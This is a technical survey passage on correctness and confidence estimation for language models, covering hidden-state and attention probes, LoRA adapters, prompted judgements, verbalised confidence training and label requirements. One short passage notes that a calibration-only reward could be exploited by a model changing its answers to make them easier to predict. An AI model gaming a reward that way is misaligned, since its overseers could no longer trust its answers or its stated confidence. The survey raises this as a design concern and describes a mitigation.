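Hidden states are not the only internal numbers a probe can use. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which decide how much each token draws on the tokens before it. For every token, a head assigns weights a₁, a₂, … that add up to one. Ostmeier and colleagues measured how widely a head spreads its attention:

spread = 1 − (a₁² + a₂² + …)

A head that puts all its weight on one token has a spread of 0, and one that divides it equally among four has a spread of 0.75. Averaging the spread over the tokens gives one number per head, or 1,024 numbers for Llama 3.1 8B, which is a quarter of the size of its hidden state.

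The measure is based on the idea that training stabilizes the attention patterns a model uses for familiar facts. The spread equals the sum of the rates at which each attention weight changes with its own score, so concentrated attention is harder to shift. Ostmeier and colleagues checked this idea at five stages in the training of OLMo 2, a 1-billion-parameter model. Spread fell more on the trivia questions the model was learning than on the others. They therefore expected wide spread to go with wrong answers.

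When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, a probe on attention spread had an average AUROC of 0.867, and one on hidden states had 0.868. This comparison favors the attention probe, which used every layer, while the hidden-state probe used only the last. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the last layer scored 0.034 below the best one. A fair comparison would use the best layer for the hidden-state probe.

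Another approach measures how easily changing the hidden state changes the model's choice of words. In *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025) took the last-layer hidden state for each answer token and found the direction that most quickly makes that token less likely. They pushed the state in that direction in five steps, recomputing the next-token probabilities after each. Their classifier used measurements such as how far they had to push before a different token became the most likely.

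AUROC rose by about 6 percentage points over the strongest earlier method, and calibration error fell by about 55 percent, across four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice and free-text exam questions. The classifier also took the original probabilities as input and had its own two-stage training, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from the pushing.

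Giving a probe more of the model's internal values does not necessarily help much. *InternalInspector I2* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2024) combined the hidden states of all 32 layers of Llama 2 7B with each layer's attention and feed-forward outputs. On trivia questions, its estimator distinguished right answers from wrong ones with 75 percent accuracy, compared with 60 percent for Azaria and Mitchell's method. But the paper also added a contrastive loss, which trains the network to place examples with the same grade close together and those with different grades far apart. Without this loss, accuracy dropped to 63 percent, so most of the improvement came from the training method.

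The hidden state from a middle layer, taken at the exact answer or just after it, is a sound first choice of input. The other inputs are worth testing against it on the same data.

### Is one direction enough?

The simplest way to build a probe needs no gradient descent. It takes the average hidden state of the right answers, μ₁, and that of the wrong answers, μ₀, and scores each new answer along the line between them:

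w = μ₁ − μ₀

This is the mean-difference direction. Its weakness is that it ignores how much the states vary for other reasons. Linear discriminant analysis corrects for this with the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each input varies within a class and how the inputs vary together:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Suppose the means of the two classes differ by 1 on each of two independent, normally distributed inputs. Within each class, the first input has a variance of 9 and the second has a variance of 1. The mean-difference direction weights the inputs equally and gets an AUROC of 0.67. Linear discriminant analysis gives the first input a ninth of the second's weight and gets 0.77.

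In practice, Σ has to be estimated, and for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers it has over 8 million separate entries. Estimation errors do the most harm in the directions that seem to vary least, because inverting the matrix gives those directions the most weight. Bhandari and colleagues explain this with a result from random matrix theory. If every direction truly has a variance of 1, the variances estimated from n examples of d inputs range from about (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))². With 4,096 inputs and 5,000 examples, the range is 0.009 to 3.6, so the inverse can exaggerate a direction's importance about a hundredfold. Shrinkage reduces the problem by mixing the estimate with a simpler matrix without correlations.

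Lee and colleagues compared these methods on three models and three datasets. The mean-difference direction averaged 0.834, linear discriminant analysis with shrinkage 0.920, and penalised logistic regression 0.952. A neural network with 256 hidden units came within 0.002 of logistic regression in every case. They concluded that the signal is mostly a shift in the mean and that complicated probes are unnecessary.

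One of their arguments is weaker than it looks. AUROC fell to 0.499 when they removed the mean-difference direction from the hidden states. Removing that direction makes the averages of the two classes identical, and logistic regression then does best by setting all its weights to zero. The drop would therefore occur even if a non-linear probe could still separate the classes. The close match between the neural network and logistic regression is better evidence, at least for supplied answers.

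The study's main limitation is that it relies on supplied answers. In a small test, the direction learned from them did not carry over to 817 answers that Qwen2.5 7B had written itself, scoring 0.477, which is no better than guessing. A linear probe trained on the model's own answers might still work.

Bhandari and colleagues used models' own answers and reached the opposite conclusion. On three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, a neural network beat linear discriminant analysis by 0.05 to 0.10 in AUROC. Poor covariance estimates can't explain the gap, because there were at least 643,000 training examples per model and shrinkage made almost no difference.

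Their labels may explain it, however. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was the right verdict. This stops the probe from using the length or style of an answer, since every kind of answer appears equally often with both labels. But it also makes the task harder for a linear probe. Suppose the hidden state contained one number for whether the answer is right (1 or −1) and another for the added word (1 for "True", −1 for "False"):

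| Answer | Added word | Hidden state | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | True | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Wrong | False | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| Right | False | (1, −1) | 0 |
| Wrong | True | (−1, 1) | 0 |

No straight line separates the two labels, and both classes have the same average, (0, 0). A linear probe would fail completely, even though a single number in the state indicates whether the answer is right. A small neural network could solve the task by combining the two numbers. This pattern is called XOR, and Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their network may be doing something like it. Their linear probes scored above chance, so the models must combine some of this information themselves. Even so, the gap between the network and the linear probes doesn't show that a neural network would outperform a linear probe with ordinary right-or-wrong labels.

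Other comparisons are mixed. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) reports 0.953 for a neural network and 0.902 for a linear probe at spotting invented names, dates and citations in long texts. The paper's AUROC and accuracy figures are identical to four decimal places, which suggests an error in at least one column. Ostmeier and colleagues tried both kinds of probe on attention spread, with models' own answers and ordinary labels. The neural network scored higher in 10 of 17 comparisons, by at most 0.026, and scored 0.18 lower in one.

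Penalised logistic regression is the sensible starting point. A neural network is worth keeping only if it does clearly better on validation questions. A poorly tuned linear probe can make the network look better than it is, so both need a proper search over penalties and layers.

### What a successful probe shows

If a probe predicts correctness on new questions, the hidden states contain information related to correctness that a simple formula can extract. The model may not use this information when it generates an answer. The probe was trained on grades from outside the model, and it may combine numbers that the model never combines.

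Orgad and colleagues found a case where a model seems not to use the information in its hidden states about which answer is right. They sampled 30 answers to each question and chose the one that the probe scored as most likely to be right. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on some kinds of question, including those where Mistral usually gave a wrong answer but occasionally the right one.

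To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change the hidden states and see whether the output changes. In activation patching, they run the model on two versions of a prompt, copy selected hidden states from one run into the other, and measure the effect. When Kumaran and colleagues disrupted the information about the answer, Gemma became worse at detecting its errors. Restoring the original state at the line break after the answer brought that ability back. Hidden states at later tokens also allowed accurate predictions, but intervening there had no such effect.

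Lee and colleagues pushed the hidden states of Qwen2.5 7B along the mean-difference direction towards the wrong-answer side, and the model chose fewer truthful options on a multiple-choice test. When they removed the direction from the hidden states, the model chose more truthful options. This is evidence that the direction affects behaviour, but only for one model and one test.

A probe can also detect something other than what it was trained to predict. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained a probe to predict the letter of the winning option in four-option science questions, using the hidden state just after the last option. The probe was highly accurate, but its accuracy collapsed when they reassigned the letters without moving the options. It could still predict the position of the winning option. In the training questions, A always came first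 and B second, so a probe that detected only position could still predict the letter.

Correctness labels carry the same risk, because right answers may also be shorter, more common or about easier subjects. A probe with a high AUROC on questions similar to its training data may be detecting these properties instead of correctness. Testing it on questions where right answers no longer tend to have these properties can help show which it detects.

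## Training low-rank adapters and a prompted yes-or-no judgement

A probe can only use the information in the target model's hidden states, so if the evidence about an answer is faint at the chosen layer and token, a better probe will not strengthen it. The alternative is to train the model itself on the graded examples, so that its hidden states become more useful for judging answers. Adjusting all the weights of even a 7-billion-parameter model takes a lot of memory and makes overfitting easy, so researchers usually train a low-rank adapter instead.

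### How a low-rank adapter works

Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices. A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns turns one vector h of 4,096 numbers into another, Wh. A low-rank adapter leaves W as it is and adds a correction:

W + (α/r) · BA

Here A has r rows and 4,096 columns, B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and training changes only A and B. The rank is r, and α is a constant that sets the strength of the correction. Kapoor and colleagues used r = 8 and α = 32, which multiplies BA by 4.

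A reduces the 4,096 numbers in an input h to 8, and B expands those 8 into 4,096 new numbers, which the model adds to Wh. B usually starts as all zeros, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original. The correction can move the output in only 8 directions out of 4,096, which keeps the number of trainable weights low.

| Trainable part | Number of trainable weights |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on one hidden state | 4,097 |
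| Rank-8 adapter on one matrix | 65,536 |
| Rank-8 adapter on two matrices in each of 32 layers | 4.2 million |
| One full matrix | 16.8 million |

*HARISSA* adapts the four attention matrices in each layer at rank 16, while *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) also adapts the three feed-forward matrices.

### What an adapter can do that a probe cannot

Suppose a token in the middle of the answer carries the useful evidence as a number z, which is 1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. An attention head at the last token gives that middle token a weight of 0.01. The last token's hidden state then receives 0.01z plus unrelated, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best possible probe on this state has an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than guessing. An adapter on the matrices that control attention could increase the weight to 0.1,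 which would raise the AUROC to 0.92.

A neural-network probe on the same state would do no better than a linear one, because the variation already obscures the evidence there. But a linear probe at the middle token might read z directly, so an adapter's advantage depends on where the competing probe is placed.

Adapters can also change several layers at once. If judging an answer requires recalling a date, finding the date in the answer and comparing the two, an adapter can strengthen each of these steps, while a probe can only use what the unmodified model has computed.

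### The 2024 comparison of probes and adapters

Kapoor and colleagues tested how much changing the hidden states helps. They used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, all now superseded. They trained the estimators on about 20,000 graded answers from 16 benchmarks covering science, common sense, reading comprehension and mathematics, and tested them on MMLU, which was not in the training data. Each estimator received the question and the proposed answer.

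| Estimator | Trainable part | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Small neural network | Network's output, computed from the last layer's hidden state |
| LoRA | The same kind of network, plus an adapter | Network's output, computed from the changed hidden state |
| LoRA + Prompt | Adapter only | Probability of a token meaning "yes" after a question about correctness |

Comparing Probe with LoRA isolates the effect of changing the hidden states, and comparing LoRA with LoRA + Prompt isolates the effect of stating the task in words. Kapoor and colleagues set aside 2,000 examples to rescale the estimators' probabilities after training.

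The probe alone beat the methods without training on multiple-choice MMLU, but not on the version without answer options. Doing well on that version required both an adapter and the prompt, and LoRA + Prompt clearly beat the probe in calibration and AUROC.

The position of the answer probably explains why the probe worked only on the multiple-choice test. A multiple-choice answer is one letter, and the last layer computes the probabilities of the possible letters, which already predict correctness well. After a free-text answer, the last layer is computing what comes next, perhaps a full stop or a new line, and evidence about the answer is less useful for that.

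Kapoor and colleagues concluded that training through the model's features is necessary for good performance. But their probe read only the last layer, and in later tests, reading middle layers and the exact answer token gave much better results. A fairer test would compare LoRA with the best probe available.

Results from 2026 suggest that the gap would shrink. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on the hidden state just before the answer in Qwen3 14B, a model that reasons before it answers. They chose the layer on validation data and found the best results about 60 to 65 percent of the way through the model. They trained the probe only on TriviaQA, yet its ECE averaged 0.056 on three other sets of factual questions. On the same sets, six versions of the model that the team fine-tuned to state their own confidence averaged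 between 0.099 and 0.236. These are short factual answers, and the fine-tuned models had the harder task of writing their confidence down. Still, the result is evidence against a general rule that frozen states are not enough. The 2024 comparison is mainly evidence against last-layer probes on free-text answers.

### Keeping the tuned model close to the original

An adapter with millions of weights can easily overfit 20,000 grades, especially over many passes. Kapoor and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps of 32 examples each, about 16 passes through the data. To limit the damage, they added a penalty for moving away from the original model:

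loss = cross-entropy on the grade + κ · D(p, q)

Here p is the original model's next-token distribution, q is the tuned model's, D measures how far apart p and q are, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies to the model's predictions for the answer text, while the cross-entropy applies to the judgement that follows.

| Training | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 29.9% | 70.2% |
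| With the penalty | 10.8% | 71.6% |

Averaged over the six models, the penalty cut calibration error by almost two-thirds but barely changed the ranking, so it mainly kept the probabilities from becoming too extreme, or too high or too low overall.

The table in the paper calls the penalty KL, for Kullback–Leibler divergence, but the appendix specifies a relative of it, the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

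D(p, q) = ½ · KL(p ‖ m) + ½ · KL(q ‖ m), with m = ½(p + q)

KL(p ‖ m) is the sum of p · log(p/m) over all tokens. If the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the tuned model gives both 0.5, m gives them 0.7 and 0.3, and D is 0.10. D is zero when the models agree and is at most 0.69. Plain KL grows without limit as one model's probability for a token approaches zero while the other's stays high. It also depends on which model comes first. Kapoor and colleagues report that neither direction of plain KL worked as well as D, so "KL" in their table is most likely shorthand for D.

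A penalty can restrict the hidden states instead of the output. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) describes a method called DART, which uses pairs of sentences, one ambiguous and one reworded to be clear. DART averages the differences between their hidden states to get a direction for each kind of ambiguity. During LoRA training, it penalises changes to the hidden states outside those directions.

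DART is meant to improve the probabilities the model gives its own answers, and it uses no separate question about correctness. On models including Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, it improved confidence estimates more than ordinary LoRA did, with little or no loss of accuracy. It also did better than a version restricted to the same number of random directions, a control needed because any tight restriction might have reduced overfitting.

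### Prompted judgements, digits and soft prompts

LoRA + Prompt trains the model to reply when asked whether an answer is correct. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) ask for a lower-case "yes" or "no". The training text ends with the true grade, and the loss is the cross-entropy on that one token.

Kapoor and colleagues used neutral labels, "i" for no and "ii" for yes. A model that has not been trained for this judgement may favour "yes" whether or not the answer is right, as Gemma 3 did when it checked its own answers. Neutral labels reduce this bias, though training can also correct it.

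The prompted form is closely related to a linear probe. A language model scores each token by multiplying the final hidden state h by a list of weights for that token, u. If the estimate compares only the two labels,

p = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)) = sigmoid((u_yes − u_no) · h)

This is logistic regression with fixed weights, so the adapter has to change h to fit them. Training starts from the judgement the model would give without training, while a new classifier starts from random weights. This difference may be why the prompt helped in the 2024 comparison.

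The evidence on this point is mixed. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) uses an adapter with a linear output instead of a prompted yes-or-no judgement, citing a finding by Kadavath and colleagues that a separate output worked better than training the model to write its estimate. That finding came from training a prediction from the question alone, with no proposed answer to judge, so the two results need not conflict. Both forms are easy to try once the graded examples exist.

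Xiao and colleagues trained rank-32 adapters on Qwen3 8B for one pass through about 10,000 graded answers. When the adapter judged Llama 3.1 8B's answers to MMLU questions, its ECE was 0.017 and its AUROC 0.857, compared with 0.219 and 0.807 for the untrained P(True). For Llama's attempts to turn questions into database queries, the adapter cut ECE from 0.352 to 0.028 but raised AUROC only from 0.891 to 0.901. The untrained P(True) already ranked these answers well, and training mostly improved its calibration.

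#### A confidence digit

A model can also reply with a digit from 0 to 9. Taking the most probable digit would allow only ten different estimates, so Wang and colleagues average the digits, weighted by their probabilities. Digit i stands for i/9, so if the model gives 9 a probability of 0.5, 8 a probability of 0.3 and 3 a probability of 0.2, the estimate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.889 + 0.2 × 0.333 = 0.833.

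Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, designed a loss for this kind of reply. It applies at the confidence token, where qᵢ is the probability of level i, N is the highest level and c is the grade:

loss = Σ qᵢ · (c − i/N)², summed over all levels i

They call this loss the tokenized Brier score. If the answer in the example is wrong, the loss is 0.759. Of this, 0.694 is the squared error of the average, 0.833², and the remaining 0.065 is the variance of the digits. The loss therefore penalises both error in the average and variance in the digits.

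As with the ordinary Brier score, the expected loss has a calibration part and a part that the stated level cannot change. If answers of a certain kind are right with probability η, the loss is therefore lowest when the model puts all the probability on the level nearest to η. For η = 0.7 and digits 0 to 9, that level is 6, which stands for 0.667. A perfectly trained model would be off by at most 0.056, half the gap between adjacent digits. Li and colleagues also tried levels from 0 to 100, which are finer but harder to use with models that split a number such as 85 into two tokens.

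They trained on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several facts, and tested on that set and four others. Average ECE fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral 8B. For Qwen2.5 7B it fell only from 0.378 to 0.287, with almost no change on school mathematics. A loss with the right theoretical minimum doesn't guarantee that a model will reach that minimum, especially on questions unlike its training data.

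Digits also work on base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Wang and colleagues found that these models stated their confidence poorly before LoRA training. After training on 5,000 trivia questions, Olmo 3 7B and 32B and Marin 8B reached AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.90 on new questions from the same set, when the training data came from the same model version being tested.

#### Soft prompts

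A soft prompt is a list of vectors inserted into a model's input as if they were tokens. Training adjusts these vectors but not the model's weights. In *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2023) used two soft prompts of 50 vectors each in a method called ASPIRE. For OPT-2.7B, the largest model they trained, each prompt contains 128,000 numbers.

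They first trained one soft prompt, placed before the question, to improve the model's answers. Using that prompt, they collected ten likely answers to each training question and graded them by word overlap with the reference. They then trained the other soft prompt, placed after the answer, to make the model's next token match the grade, "correct" or "wrong", with the loss applied only at that token. Because the first prompt stayed fixed, this training could not change the answers.

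The final score combined the learned judgement with the answer's length-adjusted likelihood:

score = 0.75 · log(likelihood) + 0.25 · log P(correct)

The table gives AUROC for OPT-2.7B. CoQA and SQuAD ask about a passage that the model can read, while TriviaQA relies on memory.

| Score | CoQA | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 0.742 | 0.817 | 0.757 |
| Learned judgement only | 0.761 | 0.764 | 0.795 |
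| Both | 0.803 | 0.844 | 0.826 |

The learned judgement alone was worse than plain likelihood on TriviaQA, but combining the two helped in every case, so each must contain information the other lacks. Later work on adapters often leaves out the likelihood, although including it takes almost no extra compute.

The variety of training answers also affected performance. On CoQA, AUROC was about 0.80 when the training answers were the ten most likely ones or came from ordinary sampling. It was 0.78 when the sampling had so little randomness that it kept repeating one answer, or so much that it produced unlikely ones. The study's main weakness is that it used word overlap to grade both the training and the test answers, so the estimator could improve its score by learning the grading method's mistakes.

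### Training a model to state its confidence in words

A user may want the model to write "Confidence: 70%" rather than have to read a token's probability. Supervised training for this needs a target number for each answer, but a single grade gives only 0 or 1. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) therefore samples several responses to each question and uses the share that are right as the target. The LoRA training loss covers only the tokens of the stated confidence and the tags around them, not the reasoning or the answer.

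The confidence targets used in training have to vary. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* trained Gemma 3 4B to state how consistently it answers. The registered plan was to train only on questions where the model's most common answer was right. This excluded 893 of 2,000 questions and left targets too alike for the model to learn from, so the experiment failed. It worked when the 893 questions were put back. The second run was not in the registered plan, so it is weaker evidence, but it is plausible that a model trained without low targets would not learn to state low confidence.

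Reinforcement learning does not need a target confidence for each answer. The model writes an answer and a confidence, a program computes a reward from the grade, and training makes responses with higher rewards more likely. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) reports that models trained this way were much better calibrated, including on tasks they had not trained on. Its reward is based on the logarithmic scoring rule, which is the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed. If the model is right 70 percent of the time, always stating 0.7 gives an average reward of −0.61. Stating 0.9 gives −0.76 and stating 0.5 gives −0.69, so the model does best by stating its true accuracy.

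A reward for calibration alone would be easy to exploit when training can also change the answers. With a squared-error reward, 1 − (p − c)², a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns as much as a right answer with a confidence of 1. Finlay and colleagues therefore keep a separate reward for being right. Their models state one confidence before reasoning and another after answering:

reward = c + f + [1 − (p_before − s)²] + [1 − (p_after − c)²]

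f is 1 if the response has the required format, and s is the share of the question's sampled responses that are right. On mathematics questions, the 7-billion-parameter model had an ECE 52.5 percent lower than that of the best method with a single stated confidence, and its accuracy was within 2.1 points of the best.

In its simplest form, this training assigns one reward to the whole response, so the reasoning, the answer and the stated confidence all change together. Finlay and colleagues describe two earlier methods, DCPO and CoCA, that apply the calibration reward only to the confidence tokens. This gives a clearer training signal and lowers the risk that the model will change its answers to make them easier to predict.

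### Adapters trained to report what a probe reads

A probe needs access to hidden states, which most commercial interfaces don't provide. Researchers can train a probe on graded answers, use it to score the model's answers, and then fine-tune the model to state those scores itself. Only the answers used to train the probe need grades.

*Making LLMs Say What They Know* (Cacioli, 2026) tested eight instruction-tuned models from four families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Before training, the models stated an average confidence of 95 to 99 percent, which did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Linear probes on seven of the eight models had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.88. Cacioli trained LoRA adapters with the probe's scores as targets. In models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the stated confidence then separated right answers from wrong ones 91 to 115 percent as well as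 the probe did.

The adapter worked less well on a 70-billion-parameter model, closing only 66 percent of the gap between stated confidence and the probe even with two-stage training. That figure comes from the probabilities of the confidence tokens, which were more informative than the number the model wrote. Token probabilities are the better measure of confidence where an interface exposes them.

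Cacioli also copied hidden states between runs to find out what the adapter had changed. Copying the state at the confidence token transferred 91 percent of the effect in one direction and 89 percent in the other, while copying a state from the middle of the question had no effect. This suggests that the untrained model contains the information but does not carry it to the position where it writes its confidence. The experiment does not identify which parts of the model the adapter repaired.

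Xi and colleagues applied the idea to reasoning models. In one example, Qwen3 14B named York, instead of Glasgow, as the first British city to be European City of Culture and stated a confidence of 85. The probe gave this answer a score of 0.665, so a program replaced 85 with 66, both in the reasoning and at the end. Another model checked that the wording still suited the new number. Xi and colleagues then fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3 14B on 10,000 responses edited this way, giving extra weight to the tokens of the final confidence.

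The table compares the resulting models. "Other sets" are three collections of factual questions that played no part in training.

| Source of the stated confidence | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Trained on the share of sampled answers that are right | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Trained with ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.815 |
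| Trained on the probe's score for each response | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Trained on the probe's average score for each question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 |

ConfTuner, which trains directly on the grades, ranked answers to unfamiliar questions best, so training on a probe's scores is not always better. But ConfTuner trains only the final confidence number. When the reasoning also mentioned a confidence, the two numbers differed by more than 20 points in 28 percent of responses, compared with 0.1 percent after training on the probe's scores.

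The share of right answers (sampled accuracy) was a surprisingly poor target, since it estimated the model's accuracy on the training questions better than the probe did. Xi and colleagues tested two mixtures of the labels. When they kept the probe's ordering of the examples but used the sampled accuracy values, ECE on the other sets was 0.145. With the ordering from sampled accuracy and the probe's values, it was 0.233. The ordering therefore mattered more than the values. They suggest that the probe's ordering is easier to learn because it comes from the model's own hidden states, while sampled accuracy also reflects facts about each question that those states don't contain. The model can only memorise such facts, which does not help on new questions.

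A model trained this way also learns its teacher's errors. On multiple-choice questions where Qwen gave the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options, the probe's average estimate was 0.67, and the trained model's confidence also stayed high.

### Cost, memory and switching the adapter off

Training an adapter takes far more computing than fitting a probe, which takes seconds. Kapoor and colleagues needed one to three GPU-days per run, on four GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory each.

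Training an adapter instead of the full model mainly saves memory. AdamW, a common training algorithm, stores a gradient and two running averages for each trainable weight, which take 12 bytes in total at 32 bits each. That is 84 gigabytes for 7 billion weights but only 50 megabytes for an adapter with 4.2 million. Memory must still hold the model's fixed weights, which take about 7 gigabytes at 8 bits each, and the intermediate results that training needs from every layer. The finished adapter takes around 8 megabytes at 16 bits per weight.

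Most of the extra computation in using an adapter comes from a second pass through the model. While writing, a model stores intermediate results for every earlier token so that it does not have to recompute them. An ordinary adapter changes those results, so the program must process the question and answer again with the adapter on. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this takes about 14 billion arithmetic operations per token, whereas a linear probe needs about 8,000 per answer. The second pass is still faster than writing the answer, because the model can process all the tokens at once.

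Some designs avoid most of this work. ASPIRE's judging prompt comes after the answer, so the stored results remain valid and the model only has to process the 50 added vectors. *Activated LoRA* (2025) also keeps the stored results valid, using an adapter that takes effect only from a fixed trigger phrase onwards. Its certainty adapter was trained on scores from a three-layer probe, rounded to 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95 percent.

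| Estimator | Extra work for each answer | Adapter while the model writes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | A few thousand operations | None |
| LoRA or LoRA + Prompt | Second pass over question and answer | Off |
| Activated LoRA | Pass over the trigger phrase | Off |
| Soft prompt after the answer | Pass over the added vectors | None |
| Confidence stated in words | A few more tokens to write | On, if training used one |

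An adapter trained only to judge has to be off while the model answers, because the graded examples describe the original model's answers and an adapted model may answer differently or not at all. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, training on the judgement alone left the network unable to answer questions. Switching the adapter off is simple if the program stores BA separately, since it can skip the correction. If the adapter has been merged into W to save time, the program also needs a copy of the original weights.

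Models that state their own confidence avoid switching the adapter on and off, but any change in their answers then becomes part of the result. Accuracy therefore needs checking before and after training, and the confidence estimates need testing on newly graded answers. *HARISSA* also keeps its adapter on. It trains the adapter together with temporary classifiers on the original model's graded answers, discards the classifiers, and fits new linear probes to the tuned model's answers. The probes therefore match the model in use, but this requires a second round of grading.

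An adapter may still work after the target model is updated. Wang and colleagues trained one on Olmo 3 7B when the model was 10 percent of the way through its initial training, then attached it to the finished model. On trivia questions it had an AUROC of 0.870, close to the 0.885 of an adapter trained on the finished model. That later adapter scored only 0.671 on the early model. These results come from a single training run on one model. After an update, a few hundred newly graded answers will show whether an old adapter still works.

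## How many graded answers are needed

A correctness estimator needs separate sets of graded answers for training, calibration (turning its scores into accurate probabilities) and testing. Xiao and colleagues had about 14,000 graded answers per model and benchmark, and used 70 percent (about 10,000) for training, 5 percent (about 700) for calibration and 25 percent (about 3,500) for testing. Claims that 1,000 graded answers are enough usually refer only to training.

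Calibration needs the fewest labels because it only has to fit a simple curve. Temperature scaling, for which Kapoor and colleagues set aside 2,000 answers, fits a single number. Xiao and colleagues trained an adapter on MMLU and tested it on TriviaQA. It ranked the TriviaQA answers as well as an adapter trained on TriviaQA (an AUROC of 0.896 against 0.895), but its ECE was 0.105 against 0.023. Calibrating it on 5 percent of the TriviaQA answers cut its ECE to 0.031. This was enough because the adapter already ranked the answers well. Calibration left its AUROC at 0.896, so it would not have fixed a poor ranking.

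### Learning curves

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues trained estimators on between 200 and 20,000 graded answers from their mixture of benchmarks and tested them on the free-text version of MMLU. About 1,000 answers were enough to beat an untrained yes-or-no judgement and a method based on repeated sampling. These baselines were weak, since sampling hardly separated right answers from wrong ones on this test. Calibration and AUROC kept improving beyond 1,000 answers, but more slowly after about 5,000.

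Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) found in *No Answer Needed* that far fewer graded answers were enough. They used mean-difference probes on the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had answered. Across six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, 160 trivia questions were enough for robust results and 2,560 worked as well as the full training set of 48,540, with larger models needing fewer questions.

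These counts leave out another 10,000 graded answers that the team used to choose the layer, though a much smaller set would probably have been enough. The curve may also have flattened because such a simple probe can't learn much more. For five of the six models, a logistic regression on OpenAI's embeddings of the question text predicted success on TriviaQA better than the probe did, so the labels contained information that the probe missed.

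Ostmeier and colleagues found that their probes on attention spread stopped improving at about 20 percent of the training data. They give the size of the full training set as 30,000 in one place and 50,000 in another, so this was about 6,000 or 10,000 labels. These probes had about 1,000 weights each, and the training and test questions came from the same dataset.

About 10,000 labels were enough for Xiao and colleagues to train adapters that worked, and about 5,000 were enough for Wang and colleagues. Without a learning curve, these results don't show whether fewer would also have been enough.

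Fewer than a hundred labels can be enough for an easier task. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) used probes to predict whether a model needed an external tool, rather than whether its answer was right. Across six models, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.89 with 90 labels and 0.89 to 0.96 with 900.

### Why the numbers differ

A simple calculation shows how the need for labels depends on the number of inputs and the strength of the signal. Suppose a hidden state varies independently in d directions, with a variance of 1 in each, and the averages for right and wrong answers are a distance δ apart. A mean-difference probe has to estimate both averages, and its errors add noise to the direction it uses. With n training examples of each class,

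AUROC ≈ Φ(δ² / √(2δ² + 4d/n))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The term 4d/n is the noise, and it equals the signal term, 2δ², when n = 2d/δ². The number of labels needed therefore grows in proportion to d and falls with the square of δ.

With d = 100 and δ = 1.35, the AUROC is 0.73 with 160 labels and 0.82 with 2,560, and its limit is 0.83. If δ is 0.5, the limit drops to 0.64, and the probe needs about seven times as many labels for the noise to match the signal. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but many are strongly correlated, so the effective d is much lower. A penalty on the weights also reduces the noise.

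#### Model size and probe size

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured such effects by training probes on 20 base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using 32 to a million labels. In the task closest to predicting correctness, the probes had to tell true statements from false ones, such as claims about which army a person had served in. The statements came from a database, not from the models, so the number of labels needed may be different for a model's own answers.

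With N for the model's size in billions of parameters and D for the number of labels, this formula describes the results:

error = floor + (0.5 − floor) · B / (B + D√N)

Here the error is 1 − AUROC, and the floor is the error that remains with unlimited labels. For the Qwen2.5 family, the floor is 0.15 · N^(−0.22) and B is 3,400. The table gives the formula's predicted AUROC for two model sizes.

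| Training labels | 8 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 5,000 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 20,000 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 100,000 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The formula's typical error on Qwen2.5 was 0.03. B varies widely between model families. It is 400 for the newer Qwen3.5, so a Qwen3.5 model needs about an eighth as many labels as a Qwen2.5 model of the same size to get equally close to its floor.

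Those figures are for a large probe that reads every token at every layer and has 100,352 weights on the 7-billion-parameter model. A linear probe that reads only the last token at one layer has 3,584. On the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the large probe did better than the linear one only with more than about 9,100 labels, so the linear probe is the better choice when there are only a few thousand.

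Adapters, however, need fewer labels than their number of weights suggests. They have millions of weights, but 5,000 to 10,000 labels were enough in the two studies above. An adapter has less to learn because it starts from a model that can already judge answers to some extent.

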